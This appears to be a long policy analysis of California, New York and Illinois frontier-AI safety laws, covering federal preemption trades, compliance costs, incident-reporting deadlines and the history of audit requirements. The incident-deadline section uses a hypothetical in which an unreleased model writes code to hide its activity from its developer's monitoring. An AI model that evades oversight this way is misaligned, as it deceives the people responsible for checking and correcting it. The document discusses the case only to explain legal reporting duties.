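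OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, so the case doesn't show what happens when a company stays quiet and the public takes the lack of a report as good news. A better test of complacency is whether California's legislators now close the gap or cite the existing law as a reason to leave it open.

A related worry is that state laws reduce the pressure on Congress to act. Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) argues that advocates have no incentive to compromise in Washington while they can go to whichever state already agrees with them. That may be true of advocates, but companies that dislike a patchwork do have a reason to compromise. United States Studies Centre's *Landmark Laws for AI Transparency* expected pressure on Washington to grow as more states followed California. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence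 in AI Regulation* offers some support for this, describing a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would turn the three states' approach into federal law while preempting other state laws. Settling the question would require knowing whether advocates and companies put more or less effort into a federal safety law after a state acts.

### Provoking preemption

State laws might also backfire, if they alarm the industry into spending heavily on a federal law that removes more protection than it adds.

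In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht, a writer who wants federal frontier safety rules, describes the political damage from the fight over preemption. Leicht focuses on Leading the Future, a super-PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections) that started with $100 million and is backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Leicht thinks it could simply warn congressional offices against talking to groups that had opposed a moratorium. Child-safety groups and unions could withstand this because voters care about their issues. Groups focused on catastrophic risk have less public support, so they could lose their access to Congress and their allies while defending themselves with money they need for other work. Fortune's *Congress Needs an AI Framework Now* (2026) adds that the argument over preemption could overshadow the federal framework.

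Trump's executive order shows that state laws can provoke retaliation. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court and threatened some of the states' broadband funding. But Trump singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination rather than a frontier law. Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in the 2026 session, on subjects from chatbots to health insurance. Repealing the three frontier laws would leave most of the patchwork that companies complain about. Some politicians who are open to preemption also insist on something in return. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

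The backlash argument holds only if the push for preemption would have been much weaker without the frontier laws. The timing suggests it would not have been, since the House passed its ten-year moratorium in 2025, before any state had enacted a law on catastrophic AI risk. However, the fight over SB 1047 had already made the industry wary.

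## The case for trading state laws for one federal standard

Some supporters of strict frontier rules would let Congress override the state laws in exchange for a good enough federal statute. They value the state laws mainly as something to bargain with. Companies want relief from a patchwork, and the courts are a slow way to get it, because a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and the challenger has to prove that law unconstitutional (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Congress could override all the state laws at once, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. In late 2025 Republicans needed seven Democratic votes to reach 60, so they had a reason to offer something in return.

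### What a federal law could add

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, has set out the most detailed terms for such a trade. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) argues that the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI, because developing these models is largely a matter of interstate commerce. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that even a federal law worded much like SB 53 could achieve more than SB 53 itself, because a federal agency could write detailed rules under it.

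In Illinois, the developer pays its own auditor, and the law requires little more than competence, independence and generally accepted standards. No state agency has explicit power under the law to fill in the details. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, revoke the licenses of lax ones and set a minimum for what an audit must cover. It could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. In Bullock's view, xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

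Bullock also wants the federal government to start building expertise now. If AI becomes a grave threat to national security, federal officials will have to deal with it, and they cannot assemble a competent regulator in a few weeks. The strength of this argument depends on the officials in charge. The Commerce Department would run the scheme Bullock has in mind, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

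### What each side would give up

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the 2024 call for Congress to preempt state AI safety laws and later worked in the Trump administration, has drafted a statute that would trade some state laws for a federal standard. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would create a three-year "national learning period" during which states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws on negligence, consumer protection and civil rights would still apply to AI.

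In return, companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they assess and limit frontier risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish how they intend their models to behave. These duties would outlast the three years. Ball explains in *Be It Enacted* that a test based on research spending would cover Safe Superintelligence, a company that spends large sums and plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. SB 53's revenue test largely exempts such companies.

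Leicht thinks this offer gives safety advocates too little. They already have SB 53, and when Ball made the offer they saw little risk of losing it, so copying it into federal law would give them little new. Leicht would ask at minimum for fairly hands-off testing before release, or light rules on how a frontier company runs itself as a whole. In exchange, Leicht would accept preemption well beyond frontier safety.

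Leicht argues for an early deal because people worried about catastrophe and people who want faster development are both losing influence. As voters come to worry about jobs and children, politicians will write AI policy around those subjects instead. Child-safety groups and unions helped defeat the 2025 moratorium because it threatened everyone's laws, but they have much less reason to spend effort on a rule about bioweapons. Leicht wanted a deal before the November 2026 midterm elections, but none had been reached by then.

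Bullock would give up fewer state laws than Leicht in exchange for a federal standard. Bullock thinks preemption should cover almost exactly what the federal duties cover, so a federal law on transparency and whistleblowers would displace only state laws on frontier AI transparency and AI whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also finds the case for federal regulation strongest in model development, but thinks state experiments with transparency may still be worthwhile in the near term.

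In the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), published on 22 November, a bipartisan council led by the governors of Maryland, Indiana, North Carolina and Utah announced its own principles to inform the incoming Congress. As Stanciuc (2026) summarizes them in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, the federal government would handle national and international risks as companies develop AI, and states would protect their residents and govern how people use AI. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents.

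That division of labor seems to leave the subject of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 to Congress. But *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026) reports that the governors will judge any preemption against their standing Principles of Federalism. In that document, revised in September 2026, the National Governors Association asks Congress to let states keep enforcing stricter standards of their own and to let them enforce the federal standard too. The governors are asking for something close to a federal floor. They allow an exception where the national interest is at risk, and an AI catastrophe is an obvious candidate, so a supporter of a federal ceiling could cite the same document.

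### The terms of a trade

A federal floor is the safer choice for anyone who values the state laws, because it leaves them in place. That also makes it harder to pass, since a company that already has to follow three states' laws gains little from a federal law added on top. A federal ceiling would stop states from setting stricter rules of their own. Companies want that single set of rules, so they may accept stricter duties to get it.

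Congress could compromise between state laws and a single federal standard. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* proposes one set of rules that state attorneys general could opt in to enforce, which would matter if a federal administration lost interest in enforcing them. Congress could also keep existing stricter state laws and block new ones, much as it did for California's car standards in 1967. Illinois would then keep its audits, but no state could go further.

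A ceiling can also have an expiry date, which Ball suggests setting at three years. Bullock prefers two and thinks three may be too long, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before *AI Federalism* appeared. An expiry date helps only if Congress lets the ceiling lapse. The Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access, as a well-drafted example with a narrow scope and a sunset clause. But Congress, which passed that law in 1998 for three years, kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016.

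Most of the drafting disputes are about the scope of preemption. Bullock's model is the Airline Deregulation Act, which barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left alone state laws on lost luggage and airport zoning, among other things. By 1978, when it passed, governments had decades of experience with air travel and Congress knew what it was displacing. The White House's 2026 proposal is vaguer. It would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that this phrase has no established meaning in preemption law.

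The draft bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte would stop states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but the scope of that phrase is disputed. Bullock expects courts to apply it to any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they train a model, possibly including some child-safety rules for chatbots. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". Most state AI laws concern products built on top of models, and a chatbot company can usually comply by changing its filters, settings or instructions. The paper makes a good case that most state AI laws would survive, but how courts would interpret the new phrase remains uncertain. Bullock says a clear one-for-one exchange would be "a very reasonable compromise" and suggests that the sponsors amend the bill to make that exchange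 explicit.

Supporters of preemption also disagree about whether it should come before federal duties. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to preempt certain state laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". Bullock argues that companies already relieved of state laws have no reason to help pass the framework, and that Congress learns nothing about which state rules work if states cannot try any. In Bullock's survey of electricity, railroads, nuclear power and other technologies, preemption always came after the federal government had decided how to regulate.

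The same problem can arise inside a single statute. If preemption starts when the president signs the bill, but the federal duties don't apply until an agency writes rules, companies may spend a year or more with neither state nor federal duties in force. Congress could avoid this by ending each state duty on the day its federal replacement takes effect.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, only to illustrate how these terms interact. Suppose today's state laws are worth 2 units of safety and a federal standard is worth 3. A ceiling bill has a 50% chance of passing, and a floor bill has a 30% chance because companies have less reason to support it. Advocates can push for only one, and if it fails, the state laws remain.

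- Ceiling bill: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5
- Floor bill: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.3

Both beat the 2 that the state laws provide alone, and the ceiling bill wins because it is likelier to pass.

Now suppose the states have an even chance of later strengthening their laws to 4. Without a federal law, state law is then worth 3 on average. A ceiling that passes still gives 3, because it blocks the stronger state laws. A floor that passes gives 3 if the states change nothing and 4 if they strengthen their laws, or 3.5 on average.

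- Ceiling bill: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.0
- Floor bill: 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.15

| | No federal bill | Ceiling bill | Floor bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| States stay at 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Even chance that states reach 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.15 |

The floor bill is now the better option, even though it is still less likely to pass, and the ceiling bill is no better than doing nothing. With these numbers, the floor bill is better than the ceiling bill when the chance of state improvement exceeds two in seven, or about 29 percent.

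Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the strength of the federal standard, the odds of passage and how much the states would have improved. If a stronger federal standard is worth 3.5 and the states still have an even chance of improving, the ceiling bill gives 3.25, compared with about 3.23 for the floor bill. If officials neglect the federal standard so badly that it is worth only 1, and the states stay at 2, the ceiling bill gives 1.5, while the floor bill or no bill would give 2.

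An expiry date on preemption makes a federal ceiling more like a floor. Suppose the federal standard is again 3, states have an even chance of improving on it, and preemption lapses halfway through the period that matters while the federal duties continue. The ceiling is then worth 3.25 if it passes. Allowing for the chance that it fails to pass, the bill is worth 3.125, almost as much as the floor bill. This assumes that states are ready to act as soon as preemption ends.

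The example leaves out the cost of complying with several laws at once, which counts in favor of a ceiling. It also leaves out any downside of a failed attempt.

### Why each side might refuse

Defenders of state law mostly object to a federal ceiling on what states can require. The three-year preemption of state laws has been the most controversial part of the Trahan–Obernolte draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but still judges it harmful on balance as written because it would stop states from building on SB 53 and its successors, which were meant as foundations. As models grow more dangerous, states would probably pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026, and the draft would block them. States have also found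 it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a federal framework that proved inadequate might stay in place for a long time.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether states would go further. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53, but New York weakened its law before it took effect, and the stricter bills in other states have stalled.

Another worry is that Congress will override the state laws in exchange for measures that don't address catastrophic risk. Child-safety rules, for example, could win enough votes for preemption. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on the White House's proposal, welcomes parts of it but says that the proposal overrides state laws where they matter most and replaces them with "essentially nothing".

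Some opponents of state regulation also dislike that version of the trade. Loesel (2026), of the free-market James Madison Institute, urged the administration to reject a reported deal that would have exchanged preemption for rules on children's online safety and digital likenesses. Loesel thought the deal would restrict Americans' online speech too much. Companies could also object to Ball's terms, since they would accept permanent duties in return for three years of relief.

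Safety groups take a risk by negotiating, because a broad deal would override state laws backed by some of their allies in the fight against the moratorium. Leicht concedes that if talks became public and then collapsed, the safety groups would have damaged those alliances without gaining a law. Leicht therefore recommends that they explore a deal privately until it looks likely to pass. Secrecy would limit the damage from failed talks, but allies who found out would have more reason to distrust the safety groups.

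## How much the state laws differ and what it costs to comply with all of them

The more the state laws differ, the more a single federal standard is worth to companies, and the more they should be willing to give up for it. As written, the laws differ little. Long passages are identical, partly because New York's RAISE Act mixes its original text with California's. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act unless California's text replaced it, then settled for the mixture, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

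### The statutes side by side

The main provisions of California's SB 53, New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 compare as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same, if at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
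| Companies with most of the duties | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates | Same, with an exemption for academic research at New York colleges | Same as California |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
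| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with court remedies | None in the Act | Yes, but no right to sue under the Act |
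| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

Published summaries disagree about two of these entries. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, like California's, but the bill the legislature passed sets a 72-hour deadline. New York's position on audits causes confusion because its legislature at first required them. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the requirement disappeared after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Like California, New York now requires a developer only to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and how far they took part in assessing each new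 model. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no equivalent to the Illinois audit in either state.

The Illinois audit covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor has no direct duty to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

Small differences in wording could matter in court. California and Illinois ask a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics in its framework, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Bullock complained that California has no realistic way to demand more from a company with a cursory framework. New York's attorney general would have a better argument for demanding more.

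Illinois copied California's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers but left out the remedies that make the ban easier to enforce. In California, an employee who wins in court can recover attorney's fees, and a judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. Illinois's SB 315 has neither provision and creates no private right to sue, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. California's whistleblower protection is also broader than the rest of SB 53, because it covers dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer builds, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

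The territorial limit in New York's RAISE Act makes no difference for a model on sale to the public, because the model will have users in the state. But the act may not cover an unreleased model that a company uses only at its California offices. California and Illinois bar their local governments from adding their own rules on frontier models.

Some of the copying introduced wrong section numbers. SB 315 exempts employees' reports under Section 30 from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. New York's exemption for internal-use summaries cites section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Courts would probably overlook these errors, but a company deciding how much to put in a confidential summary may not want to rely on that.

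### One incident, three laws

A hypothetical incident shows how the deadlines interact. In March 2027, a large frontier developer with staff in all three states is using an unreleased frontier model to write its software.

- On Monday 1 March, engineers notice gaps in the logs that record what the model does.
- At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March, they find code that the model wrote to hide its activity from the company's monitoring. No test was under way, and the hidden activity points to a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company now has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.
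- At 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March, an internal review confirms it.

The incident injures nobody, but it falls into the one category that requires no harm, a model deceiving its own developer.

| Law | When the report is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m., or possibly Thursday 11 March | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
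| SB 53 | Thursday 18 March, or possibly Tuesday 23 March | Office of Emergency Services |

Some reporting deadlines are uncertain because of how the laws define when the reporting period starts. New York's 72 hours start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when the facts support a reasonable belief that one has, and the law does not specify which applies if the dates differ. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, mentions only the determination. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, so a slow internal review does not extend the deadline. California's 15 days start with "discovering" the incident, which could mean either the determination or the reasonable belief.

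The company has to notify four offices, but it can send them much the same text because each state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A careful developer would write the report by Saturday morning and send it to all four offices at once. The short deadline means engineers who are still working out what the model did must stop to brief the lawyers, but officials hear about the incident at least 12 days earlier than California's law requires.

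No state accepts a report to another state in place of its own. Each would accept a report made under a federal rule that it has recognized as equivalent, though New York would still require a copy. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that both federal statutes and federal guidance can qualify, so a federal agency could in principle merge most of the reporting without an act of Congress, if it published suitable guidance and all three states recognized it.

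The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines by the type of harm an incident causes. CSIS lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. According to that list, the company in the example would have to report in Europe only if the model's hidden activity amounted to one of these harms. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach, the report would be due by 8 March, counting from the 3rd.

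The European code is stricter about some other incidents. Suppose a model wrecked a power station's control system beyond repair, causing $200 million in damage, but hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer. The European code would require a report within two days, while none of the state laws would require one, because the damage is below $1 billion.

### How to govern, and what to govern

CSIS compared nine sets of rules for frontier AI and found that they contain similar safety practices but differ in scope. Six were state bills, including the vetoed SB 1047 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the European code, voluntary commitments that companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. They differ over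 which companies and risks they cover, how large a model must be, and how much harm counts as catastrophic.

That finding fits the whole set better than it fits the three laws in the table. Most of the disagreement over scope comes from Europe or from bills that never passed, such as SB 1047, which would have put duties on suppliers of computing power. The EU applies its heaviest duties from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and its code counts large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that in May 2026 put three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The first number is probably too low, since developers often keep their computing budgets secret, but the choice of threshold clearly has a large effect on how many models are covered.

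The California, New York and Illinois laws cover almost the same models and dangers. They differ on procedure, which costs companies less than differences in coverage would. Because the definitions are shared, a company can assess each model once and send the results to several states, instead of working out which of its models count in each state and assessing them for different dangers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the laws as an apparently coordinated set, with transparency from California, an oversight office from New York and audits from Illinois.

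The state laws may diverge even without new legislation. New York's office can write regulations, and the three states' attorneys general could interpret a word such as "materially" differently. The laws would also diverge if California's legislature raised the computing threshold after a yearly review by the state's Department of Technology and the other two states did not. Some models would then be covered in those two states but not in California.

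### What compliance costs

Public figures for what frontier developers spend to comply with these laws are hard to find, and the statutes contain no estimates. Most warnings about cost are general. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* said that SB 53 could impose "heavy compliance burdens". Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, objected that proposals in California and New York would require complex and costly administrative processes. They published this forecast for the investor Andreessen Horowitz before any of the three laws had taken effect.

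Once all three laws are fully in force, a developer will write one framework and review it once a year. It will also publish one transparency report for each new model, and in every state it can use the system card it would probably have published anyway. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which is a small technical task.

The duplicated work is in the filings. On the default schedule, a developer sends California, New York and Illinois each a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, which makes twelve filings a year, eight of them essentially copies. It also files an ownership statement every year in Illinois and every other year in New York, and pays each of those two states a share of what it spends on administering its law, with no cap on the charge. Lawyers and compliance staff can handle nearly all of this once the safety team has done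 the underlying assessment, which the team would have to do even if only California had a law.

The yearly audit in Illinois will take more of the safety team's time. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, and someone has to find and explain that evidence. For questions about a model evaluation, a safety researcher will often have to do this. To protect its secrets, the company may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking, which will probably slow the work. It won't be clear whether an audit takes the safety team days or months until after the duty begins in 2028.

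So the differences among the laws currently lead mostly to duplicate forms. The audit could take up a noticeable amount of safety effort, but so would the same requirement in a federal law.

### Who supported the laws, and what that suggests about cost

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). CSIS notes that legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

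eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that industry groups pushed hard for Governor Hochul's proposals to cut fines from as much as $30 million to $1 million and extend the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. They got most of the reduction in fines but not the longer deadline.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. The trade groups TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply to requests for comment, according to a news report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished after the Illinois House vote.

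In committee, one critic said that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that later amendments specified who may carry out audits, protected proprietary information and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Those who asked for changes included Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the advocacy group Secure AI. The bill as passed requires auditors to show competence and to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

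The simplest explanation for the two companies' support is that they expected compliance to be cheap. They already published safety frameworks and system cards, and OpenAI has said it wants the states' shared approach to become a national one. Trade groups represent many companies that SB 315 does not cover, which may fear that mandatory audits of the largest developers will become a model for rules on everyone else.

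A less flattering explanation is that large companies like rules that smaller rivals find harder to follow. A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with all three laws cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.05 percent for one with $10 billion. But developers below the threshold need no framework or audit and face no fines, so these laws do little to hold back start-ups. Any disadvantage would fall on companies that have just crossed the threshold and on large developers that have spent little on safety. One purpose of the laws is to make that second group catch up on safety.

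OpenAI's position on another Illinois bill suggests that it was more worried about lawsuits than paperwork. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company was backing SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill. After such a disaster, a company could lose far more in court than the $3 million fine that SB 315 allows. But the episode is ambiguous, because Chris Lehane of OpenAI later called the company's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

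These positions are better evidence about the current laws than about state regulation in general. Companies that accept requirements to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit may still oppose a law that dictates how they test a model or when they must stop training one.

### What a different fourth law would change

Michigan's pending bill would depart from the shared definitions. According to CSIS, the bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing power if the developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months. Some of those models would fall well below 10^26 operations, so a developer would need a second list of covered models and might have to assess more of them. It could probably use much the same tests, because the bill also addresses weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by a model.

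In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for a much stricter California law, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The baseline standards would apply to all AI developers, so the complaint that costly rules benefit large firms would become much stronger unless the legislature kept an exemption for smaller companies.

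Such a law would be expensive mainly because it is strict. A developer can comply with a strict law in California and a light one in Illinois by meeting California's requirements, and a federal law with the same requirements would cost about as much. Critics who object to the expense would then be objecting to the requirements, whichever government set them.

The patchwork would also hurt safety if several states required different versions of the same difficult work. Suppose California required one test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and New York required another. The few people qualified to run those tests would have to run both on every new model, leaving them less time to improve safeguards. States could avoid much of this by accepting each other's test results, but so far none of the three states accepts even an incident report filed with another.

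## Whether one state's law changes practice nationwide

New York and Illinois copied much of their laws from California. For the laboratory argument to hold, states have to copy rules because those rules worked elsewhere. The third-party audit requirement is a good test of this, because legislators in all three states considered one between 2024 and 2026 and only Illinois kept it. The test of the California effect is whether developers changed their practices nationwide after SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

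### SB 1047 and its audit

SB 1047 would have gone much further than SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

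SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 contains no such ban. SB 1047's maximum fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model would have risked a $100 million fine for a first violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. At SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as in New York's original RAISE Act.

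From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was meeting these duties. A state agency would have written rules for the auditors, and the state could have fined an auditor who deliberately or recklessly broke them.

In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, so it would apply strict standards to even basic uses of a large system while ignoring whether a smaller one was making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He did not object to state regulation as such, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. The veto ended the bill's audit requirement, but the message did not mention audits, so other states learned nothing from it about whether audits were a good idea.

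### From a vetoed bill to an Illinois law

The experts Newsom convened after the veto recommended outside assessments of AI models, and in July 2025 an Assembly committee added a yearly audit requirement to SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the requirement would not start until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the bill 9 to 0. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that developers would define their own safety protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them". Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* as it stood that summer, an auditor would have checked whether developers followed their protocols and sent the attorney general a short summary of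 each audit.

By 5 September the bill no longer included the audit. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote, gives no reason. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying. Some of the late changes favored companies, such as an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but others did not. For example, the number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk catastrophic fell from more than 100 to more than 50.

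An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, and CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition. Accounts differ on when the state dropped it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that the state passed the requirement and then removed it during negotiations. But Phillips-Robins and Singer compared the state bills provision by provision a month after New York's legislature voted, and they found no audit duty in the RAISE Act. The legislature therefore probably dropped the requirement before it voted.

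Illinois revived the requirement in 2026, and some of its wording matches SB 1047. Both texts require the auditor to examine the company's internal controls closely, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and both require the lead auditor's signature. A provision from a bill that California's governor had vetoed thus became law in another state less than two years later, though in a form that made the auditor's task easier.

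| | What the auditor checks | Audits start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, including the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | 2026 | Vetoed |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Compliance with the developer's own safety protocol | 2030 | Removed before the final vote |
| SB 315 (2026) | Compliance with the Act's framework and transparency duties | 2028 | Signed into law |

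The Illinois auditor mostly has to consider whether a developer did what it said it would do, whereas SB 1047's auditor would have had to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. The NYU Stern Center defends the Illinois approach as realistic because experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

Illinois required audits and left the market to supply the auditors. In September 2026, California passed two laws that create state-recognized auditors, but it still does not require any frontier developer to hire one.

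The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) traces this approach to an objection from industry. In a letter about one of the bills, AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the system of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have certification, clear standards and legal accountability, as accountants do. The committee noted that audit requirements had also been removed from other California bills, on health care and chatbots, and concluded that the main obstacle was the absence of an auditing system rather than a lack of interest in audits.

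That conclusion may be too generous to the trade groups. When SB 813 proposed a state commission to write standards for auditors, several of the groups opposed it. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could know enough about every field in which companies use AI. That argument is reasonable, but the groups' opposition suggests that the lack of standards was not their only reason for resisting audits.

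AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register. Earlier versions would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit.

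SB 813 concerns a more expert kind of assessor, called an independent verification organization. The same agency must set up a system for selecting and regulating these organizations by 1 January 2028, choosing ones that have shown they can assess the risks of an AI model. It must also convene working groups to identify standards, and report their findings to the legislature. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill originally would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of these organizations had certified its model, leaving the injured person to disprove it. Legislators removed this incentive, and later the standards commission.

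The resulting scheme is voluntary. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it the first of its kind in the nation. However, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia. The claims may be compatible, since Akerman says those two states told agencies to study the idea first.

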